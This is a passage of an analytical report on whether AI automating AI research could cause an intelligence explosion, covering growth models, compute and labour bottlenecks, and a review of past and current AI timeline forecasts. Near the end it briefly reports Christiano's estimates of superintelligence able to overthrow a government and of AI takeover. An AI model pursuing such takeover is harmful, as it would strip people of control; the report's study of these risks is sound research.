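If φ is below 1, a team of fixed size improves the software by a smaller percentage each year. The lower φ is, the faster the work gets harder.

Now suppose that AI takes over the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do the work of roughly twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A^λ / A^(1 − φ), which rises over time only if λ is larger than 1 − φ. Economists usually write this condition as a ratio:

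r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

If λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 0.8, then r = 1.25. Each doubling of the software doubles the number of AI researchers but makes the work only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times harder, so the next doubling takes 1.74/2, or 87%, as long as the last. If 1 − φ is 1.25 instead, r is 0.8. Each doubling then makes the work 2.38 times harder, so the next one takes 119% as long.

The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty about a million times.

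| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 87% | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.05 | 97% | 8.7 years | 14.9 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.95 | 104% | 11.8 years | 28.9 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 24.6 years | 164 years |

If r is 1.25, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. As with Chalmers's four-year example, that can't happen in practice, because each round of improvement takes time.

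Whether the value is 1.05 or 0.95 determines whether growth speeds up or slows down in the long run, but has little effect on the first ten doublings.

Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1 and economists would describe the process as fizzling out. Suppose r is 0.8, but automation multiplies research effort by ten on the day it starts. The first doubling of software efficiency then takes five weeks instead of a year, and software becomes a thousand times as efficient in two and a half years, even though each doubling takes longer than the one before.

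### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

To estimate r, economists look for a field where progress stayed steady while research effort grew. If the growth rate of A is constant, then R^λ and A^(1 − φ) must be growing at the same rate, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. This ratio is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

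The best-known data come from Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that research effort was rising substantially across many industries while output per researcher was falling sharply. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Sceptics such as Thorstad use evidence of this kind to argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, but the figures for chips imply an r of about 5. The 18-fold increase in research effort is only a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 22 times in those 45 years or so. Ideas about chips got much harder to find, yet r stayed far above 1. There was no explosion because denser chips didn't do the work of chip engineers. For the US economy as a whole, the same study's figures imply an r of only about a third, so there is no single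 historical value that we could apply to AI.

Other economists dispute the finding itself. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Fort and several co-authors studied more than four decades of data on American firms, including their research spending and patents. They found that firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per dollar, and were about as good as ever at turning ideas into growth. EIG admits that this leaves a mystery. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* describes the opposing evidence: productivity in many fields has grown no faster than before, although the number of researchers has risen sharply. If firms get as much from research as they used to, the extra research should have produced faster growth. One possible explanation is that patents are a poor measure of ideas, since a firm can get more of them by patenting smaller ideas.

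In their November 2026 essay "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?", the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked for diminishing returns in AI. According to the summary by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of AI improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

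The conclusion does make an intelligence explosion less likely, but Moore's law shows that it is compatible with an r above 1. The increasing amount of computing needed for each unit of progress is even weaker evidence against an explosion, because it depends on the unit. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. On that scale, each further point takes about 17% more computing than the last, and this would also be true during an intelligence explosion.

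### Estimates for software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies this reasoning to software alone. They conclude from past software progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. In another Forethought report that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate implies an explosion, but the lower part of the range falls far short of that.

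The range is wide partly because nobody has a good count of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6, if staff numbers doubled, and exactly 1 if they tripled. These estimates also count all staff, including salespeople and lawyers.

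A deeper problem with counting only people is that the companies were buying computing power at least as quickly as they were hiring, so their researchers could run more and larger experiments. If those experiments produced much of the progress, automating the researchers without adding chips will achieve less than these estimates suggest.

### Too few chips for the experiments

Economists describe this bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally at the start, and a company adds AI researchers until it has 1,000 times as much research labour, but no more computing power for experiments. If σ is 2, research output rises 266-fold. If σ is 1, it rises 32-fold. If σ is 0.5, it roughly doubles, and no number of extra researchers can raise it beyond that. If σ is near zero, output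 barely rises, because the extra researchers can't run more experiments without more computing power.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from data on hiring and computing at leading AI companies. If companies can easily replace researchers with computing power, they should buy much more of it per researcher when its price falls relative to salaries. In their baseline model, the companies did, and the two inputs were strong substitutes. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ was about zero.

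The two models give different results because they use different units. In the baseline, the unit is a calculation, which has become much cheaper compared with a researcher's time. In the alternative, the unit is in effect a frontier-sized experiment, which has become more expensive. The price of such an experiment rises about 3.4-fold a year, as fast as spending on the largest training runs. An estimate near zero means that the companies hardly changed the number of these experiments per researcher as the price rose.

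The right unit depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Often they can, because results on small models help to predict results on large ones. But Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others suggesting that algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and about 2.5-fold at the frontier. If better algorithms help mostly in very large training runs, a company whose computing power stopped growing would eventually gain little from new ones. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably object that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs, and that they would look for different ones if their stock of chips were fixed.

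Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are limited, especially on research computing and wages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with others, calls their findings inconclusive. So people who cite their study in support of either side are claiming more than Whitfill and Wu do.

AI systems that do research use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably thinks the extra labour is worth more than the experiments it gives up, at least at the current margin.

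### Tasks that still need people

People are a bottleneck as well, for as long as some research tasks need them. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how far the remaining tasks hold up the rest. (This is Benjamin Jones, a different economist from the Charles Jones of the 1995 model.)

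Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a limit on what partial automation can do. Suppose AI can perform a share α of research tasks, L people do the rest, and the company has unlimited computing power. Research capacity still can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, which is below 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If σ is 0.5 and AI performs 90% of the tasks, capacity can't exceed 100 times that of the people alone. If AI performs 99%, the limit is 10,000 times. If σ is near zero, the limits are only 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%.

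These limits allow an enormous speed-up, but a company gets near them only with vast amounts of computing power. They rise very steeply as the last few tasks are automated, so going from 90% to 99% automation of research matters much more than going from 50% to 59%. In Tadepalli's model, software progress can sustain itself only if AI both takes over new tasks fast enough and becomes efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does.

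### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. In their model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1: the response of research effort to AI capability, the response of capability to software efficiency, and r.

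They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use the relation between training compute and the Epoch index, assuming that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling training compute. Tripling efficiency then adds about seven points on the index.

They found almost no evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so they calculated that it would have to add about 15% per index point for efficiency to keep tripling each year. At that rate, the seven points gained in a year roughly triple research effort, which is the increase needed to triple efficiency again the following year.

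They then made a rough comparison with experience. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Its later model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers Anthropic surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI made them four times as fast. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, so the seven points gained in a year would multiply research effort by less than two. On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs, and progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

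Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A speed-up in people's own tasks also overstates the gain in research as a whole, because research needs experiments too. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. If that range is right, the loop would have to be about three and a half to seven times as strong as it is. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates a shortfall of roughly 5 to 10 times, but his estimate isn't independent because he bases it on Cunningham and colleagues' model. By contrast, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, because they now merge eight times as much code per day. METR's later study of acceleration at Anthropic addresses the question more directly.

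An average over the whole period could also hide a recent change. If AI gave no help over the first eight of the 16 points and the entire fourfold gain came over the last eight, recent models would have added 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the response is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Which inputs are solid

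Only some of the inputs to this calculation are measurements, and even those have gaps.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | 3-fold a year | An estimate from 2024; data on later models are poor |
| Growth of research staff | 3-fold a year | Total headcount at AI companies |
| Growth of computing for experiments | 3-fold a year | Growth of the world's stock of AI chips |
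| Growth of AI labour in research | Left out | No spending figures from the companies |
| Index points per doubling of efficiency | 4.5 | Data on training compute, plus the assumption that efficiency has the same effect |
| Speed-up of research from AI | 4-fold over 16 points | Engineers' own estimates |

The value of r depends on the first four rows, and plausible changes to them reverse the conclusion. The next table keeps everything else fixed and compares the gain each r requires with the observed 9%. The sixfold growth in research effort is invented to allow for a rapid rise in AI labour. The other growth rates are ones Cunningham and colleagues cite.

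| Software efficiency per year | Research effort per year | r | Gain needed per index point | Does 9% suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 0.6 | 25% | No |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 | 18% | No |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers every stage of training. If it is right, the loop may already be strong enough. But it is hard to reconcile with the other inputs. Tenfold growth in efficiency should add about 15 index points a year, and fivefold growth in training compute about ten more, yet the best score has risen by only 14 points a year. Even the threefold estimate implies a slightly faster rise than that. This mismatch makes the last row of the table less likely than the others, but it doesn't refute the tenfold figure, because training compute for recent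 models is uncertain.

Tadepalli accounted for this uncertainty by running his model many times with different input values. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the runs. He estimates that AI is probably taking over new tasks fast enough for this to happen, while progress in efficiency is right at the threshold. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than any other input. The 49% is a reasonable summary of what past trends imply under one model. It isn't the probability of an explosion, because it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong or that companies or governments decide to stop.

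### Why an acceleration might stop

These calculations concern the strength of the loop at a given moment, and r can change. If AI can improve only some of the processes in a training run, the others will eventually hold up progress, as in Thorstad's argument about slow parts. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI learns to help with whatever is holding it up.

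In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human experts needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain. The agents made their first gains cheaply but levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, apparently because they had quickly used up the easy improvements. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general, but they directly show diminishing returns to AI labour.

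An acceleration could also be limited to work that is easy to test automatically, such as algorithms, programs and many mathematical proofs. The fifth component claim would then be true, but the sixth might still be false.

### Chips and money as further loops

The models so far hold computing power fixed, which makes an explosion harder to achieve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. It shows that loops too weak to sustain themselves separately can do so together.

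For example, suppose 1% better software speeds up discovery by 0.6% in software and 0.5% in chip design, and 1% better chips speed it up by 0.5% in software and 0.6% in chip design. Neither field can sustain an acceleration by itself, because a 1% improvement in either one speeds up its own discoveries by only 0.6%. But if both improve by 1%, discoveries in each field speed up by 1.1%, which is more than 1%, so growth accelerates.

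Part of the economic loop already exists, since AI companies spend revenue from their products on chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four economists, reports that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But much of the money came from investors who expect future profits, so this growth doesn't show that AI revenue is funding the expansion. Local opposition can interrupt the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

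These loops are slower than the software loop because they depend on factories, power stations and investors. The condition for acceleration doesn't reflect this, because r measures a loop's strength, not its speed. If r were 1.25 and the first doubling took ten years instead of one, the thousandfold gain in the first table would take 58 years.

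## How past forecasts turned out and what experts now expect

The economic models depend on inputs that nobody has measured well, so people often ask experts what they expect instead. Experts have been naming dates for human-level AI since the 1960s, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were. Sceptics also made forecasts, which should be checked in the same way.

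Bayes' rule gives a fair way to compare two forecasters, which is to divide the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. If an event occurs, someone who gave it a 40% chance did twice as well on that question as someone who gave it 20%. The method only works with stated probabilities, which many of the best-known predictions lack.

### The early dates

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. They didn't, but he had claimed only better than even odds. If he meant 55%, he gave the actual outcome a 45% chance, and a sceptic who said 10% did twice as well by giving it 90%. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, hedged less. He wrote in the same year that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

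In 1988, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about ten trillion calculations per second, and he correctly predicted that a supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, but nobody had human-level AI then or in 2010, because nobody knew what program would produce it.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, so both forecasts can soon be checked.

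### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's record is the easiest to count because he published so many predictions. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists what he expected for 2009 and 2019. In a 2010 essay, he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and so claimed a success rate of 86%.

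Kurzweil had reasons to grade himself generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision. One of them, the Singularity University, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the predictions instead. Their grades for the 2009 predictions, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil*, were mixed and well below Kurzweil's 86%.

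The predictions for 2019 did considerably worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide about the other 10%.

Part of the gap between Kurzweil and his graders comes from the grading rules, because many of his predictions have several parts. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right, a strict grader who requires all three has a 34% chance of passing it, while a lenient grader who requires only two has a 78% chance. One reader who graded some of Kurzweil's predictions strictly gave him 10–20%, while a more lenient grader had given him over 50%. The strict rule is better for judging whether Kurzweil foresaw a particular world, and the lenient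 rule is better for judging whether he noticed the right trends.

Vagueness also affects the score, in either direction. A charitable grader will count a vague prediction as true. But graders who misunderstand what Kurzweil meant will usually mark him wrong, because they are judging a claim about the future that nobody intended, and most such claims are false.

The volunteers' data include an average verdict for every statement, but Armstrong didn't publish a score for each field. The misses that people mention most concern virtual reality. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 phone calls would include three-dimensional images convincing enough to make the other person seem present, and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. A reader who had graded the earlier set thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better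 on software. His example was the prediction that large neural networks would be in wide use, which most people would have dismissed in 1999.

That's only one reader's impression, but it raises some doubt about Kurzweil's method. He got his dates by extending hardware trends, and his hardware predictions seem to have done worse than his software ones.

### Dates that stay twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI in general, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dated predictions put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Old predictions followed this pattern as well as recent ones, and the old ones had already failed. If people in 1960 and people in 2000 both say "in about twenty years", the answer probably depends more on what length of time feels comfortable to predict than on evidence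 about machines.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested what Kevin Kelly had called the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict that the technology they long for will arrive just before they die. If that were so, the predicted dates should cluster around the end of each forecaster's expected life, but they found no such cluster. This weakens one version of the religious comparison, at least as an explanation of the dates. They also found no clear difference between the dates given by experts and by other people, which is a worse result for the experts than being too optimistic.

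Some predictions can't be scored by waiting for a date. Armstrong and Sotala separate dated forecasts from conditional ones, such as Robin Hanson's 1994 claim that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. Good's intelligence explosion is also conditional. His date was wrong, but that doesn't test his argument, because nobody has yet built the machine it starts from.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases more closely, including Kurzweil's book and two well-known philosophical attacks on AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that everyone should give wider ranges. They also thought that explicit models do better than an expert's judgement alone.

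### How the doubters did

Doubters were right about Good's and Simon's dates, and right to expect less of 2019 than Kurzweil did. But they have also been wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a year before GPT-4 appeared.

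A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with superforecasters in 2022 is a better test than those essays because it produced numerical forecasts. The superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Williams recounts that AI achieved this in July 2025.

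The AI specialists in the tournament did somewhat better, giving it about 9%. Two well-known advocates published odds on the same result in early 2022. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave it about 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. By the rule above, Christiano did about three and a half times as well as the superforecasters on this question, and Yudkowsky at least seven times as well.

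However, they all thought it unlikely, so none of them can claim to have foreseen it. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times. The result is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about how soon AI will pass particular tests, but only weak evidence that Yudkowsky is right about everything else, because his other claims would need to be tested with similar questions.

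### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he expected language models that reason step by step in text, training runs costing over $100 million, and controls on exports of AI chips. Williams says the scenario has held up surprisingly well. Such a detailed story is harder to get right by luck than a yes-or-no question, because it can go wrong in many ways.

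In *AI 2027*, Manuel quotes Kokotajlo's later comment that he had intended to continue the story to human-level AI and beyond. He stopped at 2026. The part that did well therefore covers AI improving under human direction, and ends before AI would take over the research.

He continued it in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, which he wrote with Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. In this scenario, AI automates programming and then AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. The year in the title was earlier than the group's own median forecasts. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". Scoring the scenario as a median forecast therefore tests a claim the group didn't make, although the title they chose may encourage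 that reading.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, compared it with events and found that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events it places in December 2027 would happen around May 2029. One low score was for uplift, the speed-up that programmers get from AI. The group explained that it had overestimated the initial uplift because METR had not yet published its experiment showing that AI tools slowed programmers down. It thought this made the grade arguably too harsh, and perhaps it did, but the initial overestimate was still a mistake.

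Naam disputes a different part of the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the scenario with data on the work that AI does inside OpenAI. In that data, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied. He still calls the forecasters stunningly accurate in many cases, and blames the discrepancy on the tests they extrapolated from.

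### What AI researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked authors at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". This means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group has kept the questions nearly identical since 2016, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, so the answers show how opinion has changed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the years by which respondents expected a 50% chance:

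| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The latest figure lies inside the 15-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. But the predicted year moved 19 years earlier in eight years, mostly after the release of ChatGPT. If researchers were only repeating a comfortable number, the last column would have stayed the same and the predicted year would have moved later. They were responding to something, though they may have responded too much or too little.

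AI Impacts also asked some of the respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable. In the 2024 round their answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. The two dates should be similar, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That can't be the whole explanation, because AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to consider only feasibility, not adoption. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual researcher was inconsistent. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests,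 while "all occupations" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. Whatever the reason, the change of wording moved the date from 2042 to 2098, so quoting only 2042 leaves out half of the result.

The sample also has problems. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round and received 2,052 answers, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing answers from people it had invited by mistake. The previous round had 2,778 respondents, and Korzekwa and his co-authors found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This suggests little bias in measurable traits such as seniority, but it doesn't show whether people with strong views about AI were more willing to reply.

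Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the respondents had seen none of the developments that prompted the 2026 announcements.

### The question about an intelligence explosion

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which some researchers also judged how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

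About three in ten called it likely or quite likely, and slightly more than half gave it about an even chance or better. This is more support than one would expect if only enthusiasts believed the argument. But respondents were asked only what would follow if the third component claim, that machines can do the research, were true. A researcher could accept the argument and still think machines are a century away from doing the research. The word "could" in the question also makes the answers harder to interpret, because someone might agree that such feedback could cause a tenfold speed-up while putting the chance that it will at 10%.

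Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would come. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

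That last difference could arise because company researchers see unpublished results and so may know more. But people who expect explosive growth also have more reason to join an AI company, and if that explains the difference, it isn't further evidence that such growth is coming. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Panels of forecasters

Surveys of conference authors reach people who know AI but may have no practice in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get both kinds of expertise. It surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

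Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the panel's experts in 71% of the forecasts. The median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Anyone who hears about AI only from those executives will therefore hear predictions of much more progress than the typical expert expects.

In another study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives median estimates of 20% for specialists in forecasting AI and 8% for superforecasters. One estimate rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This was presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the specialists' was already 20%.

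This is the closest any panel comes to the fourth component claim. Six years of progress in two is a threefold speed-up, far less than the tenfold one in the AI Impacts question. These forecasters thought that even if AI could do a month of research better than people, a threefold speed-up would probably not follow.

### The updates of November 2026

In early November METR published its estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. Within a week the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that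 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

The group had changed its forecasts several times in the year before. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, and Kokotajlo himself predicted "around 2030". By April his median for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

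Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and this group deserves credit for publishing each change with its reasons. But a median that moves three years in three months was never precise to within a year or two. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion.

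Their new dates come from several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending workers' own estimates of uplift gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the old model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also have to match a smaller speed-up in May.

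The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods are not independent. They use the same few facts about one company.

The underlying estimate is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from a 1.3-fold to a threefold increase in the pace of progress, and attributed perhaps 80% of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress 1.7 times. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who also publishes forecasts, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year. The bottom of the range is therefore in line with Greenblatt's forecast, but if the top is right, even the new forecasts may be too slow.

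A year earlier, Greenblatt had instead overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with AI possibly reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August. It didn't, and he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. People who follow the field full-time were therefore too optimistic about 2025 and too cautious about 2026.

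Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks the November updates go in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of the updates only make up for a failure to react earlier. He puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His complaint about the timing is reasonable, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing an acceleration for months, and anyone who expected METR to confirm it should have changed their forecast before the report came out.

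Christiano's warnings that month attracted more attention because he has a reputation for caution. He helped to invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which is that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast as they can.

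He argues mainly by comparing AI research with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and that machine learning could be next. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and that its experiments need more computing power. This could matter a great deal, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips.

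### Why the dates are so far apart

The predictions in the next table look like one disagreement about one date, but the forecasters answered different questions at different times.

| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
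| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, before November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers to the best human ones | About 2030 |
| Lifland, November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

An AI researcher that can replace people needs to be good at only one kind of work, so it could arrive years before a machine that can do everything. Lifland's forecast of 2027 and the surveyed researchers' forecast of 2042 could in principle both be right, but only if the AI researcher didn't then speed up progress much, which is the issue in the fourth claim.

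An October 2026 poll by the website Cybernews shows how much judgments about AI progress depend on what people count as success. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that, of 103 researchers, 22% thought human-level AI already existed. The definition required only that a system match a well-trained person on a broad range of intellectual tasks. Yet 52% thought reaching human-level AI would take a fundamental breakthrough. 26% believed AI could already improve itself with little human help, which even the most alarmed forecasters don't expect until 2027. Because the sample was so small, chance alone could shift the 22% by about eight points either way, and there is no way to know how typical the 103 researchers were.

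### Whether a good record on capabilities carries over

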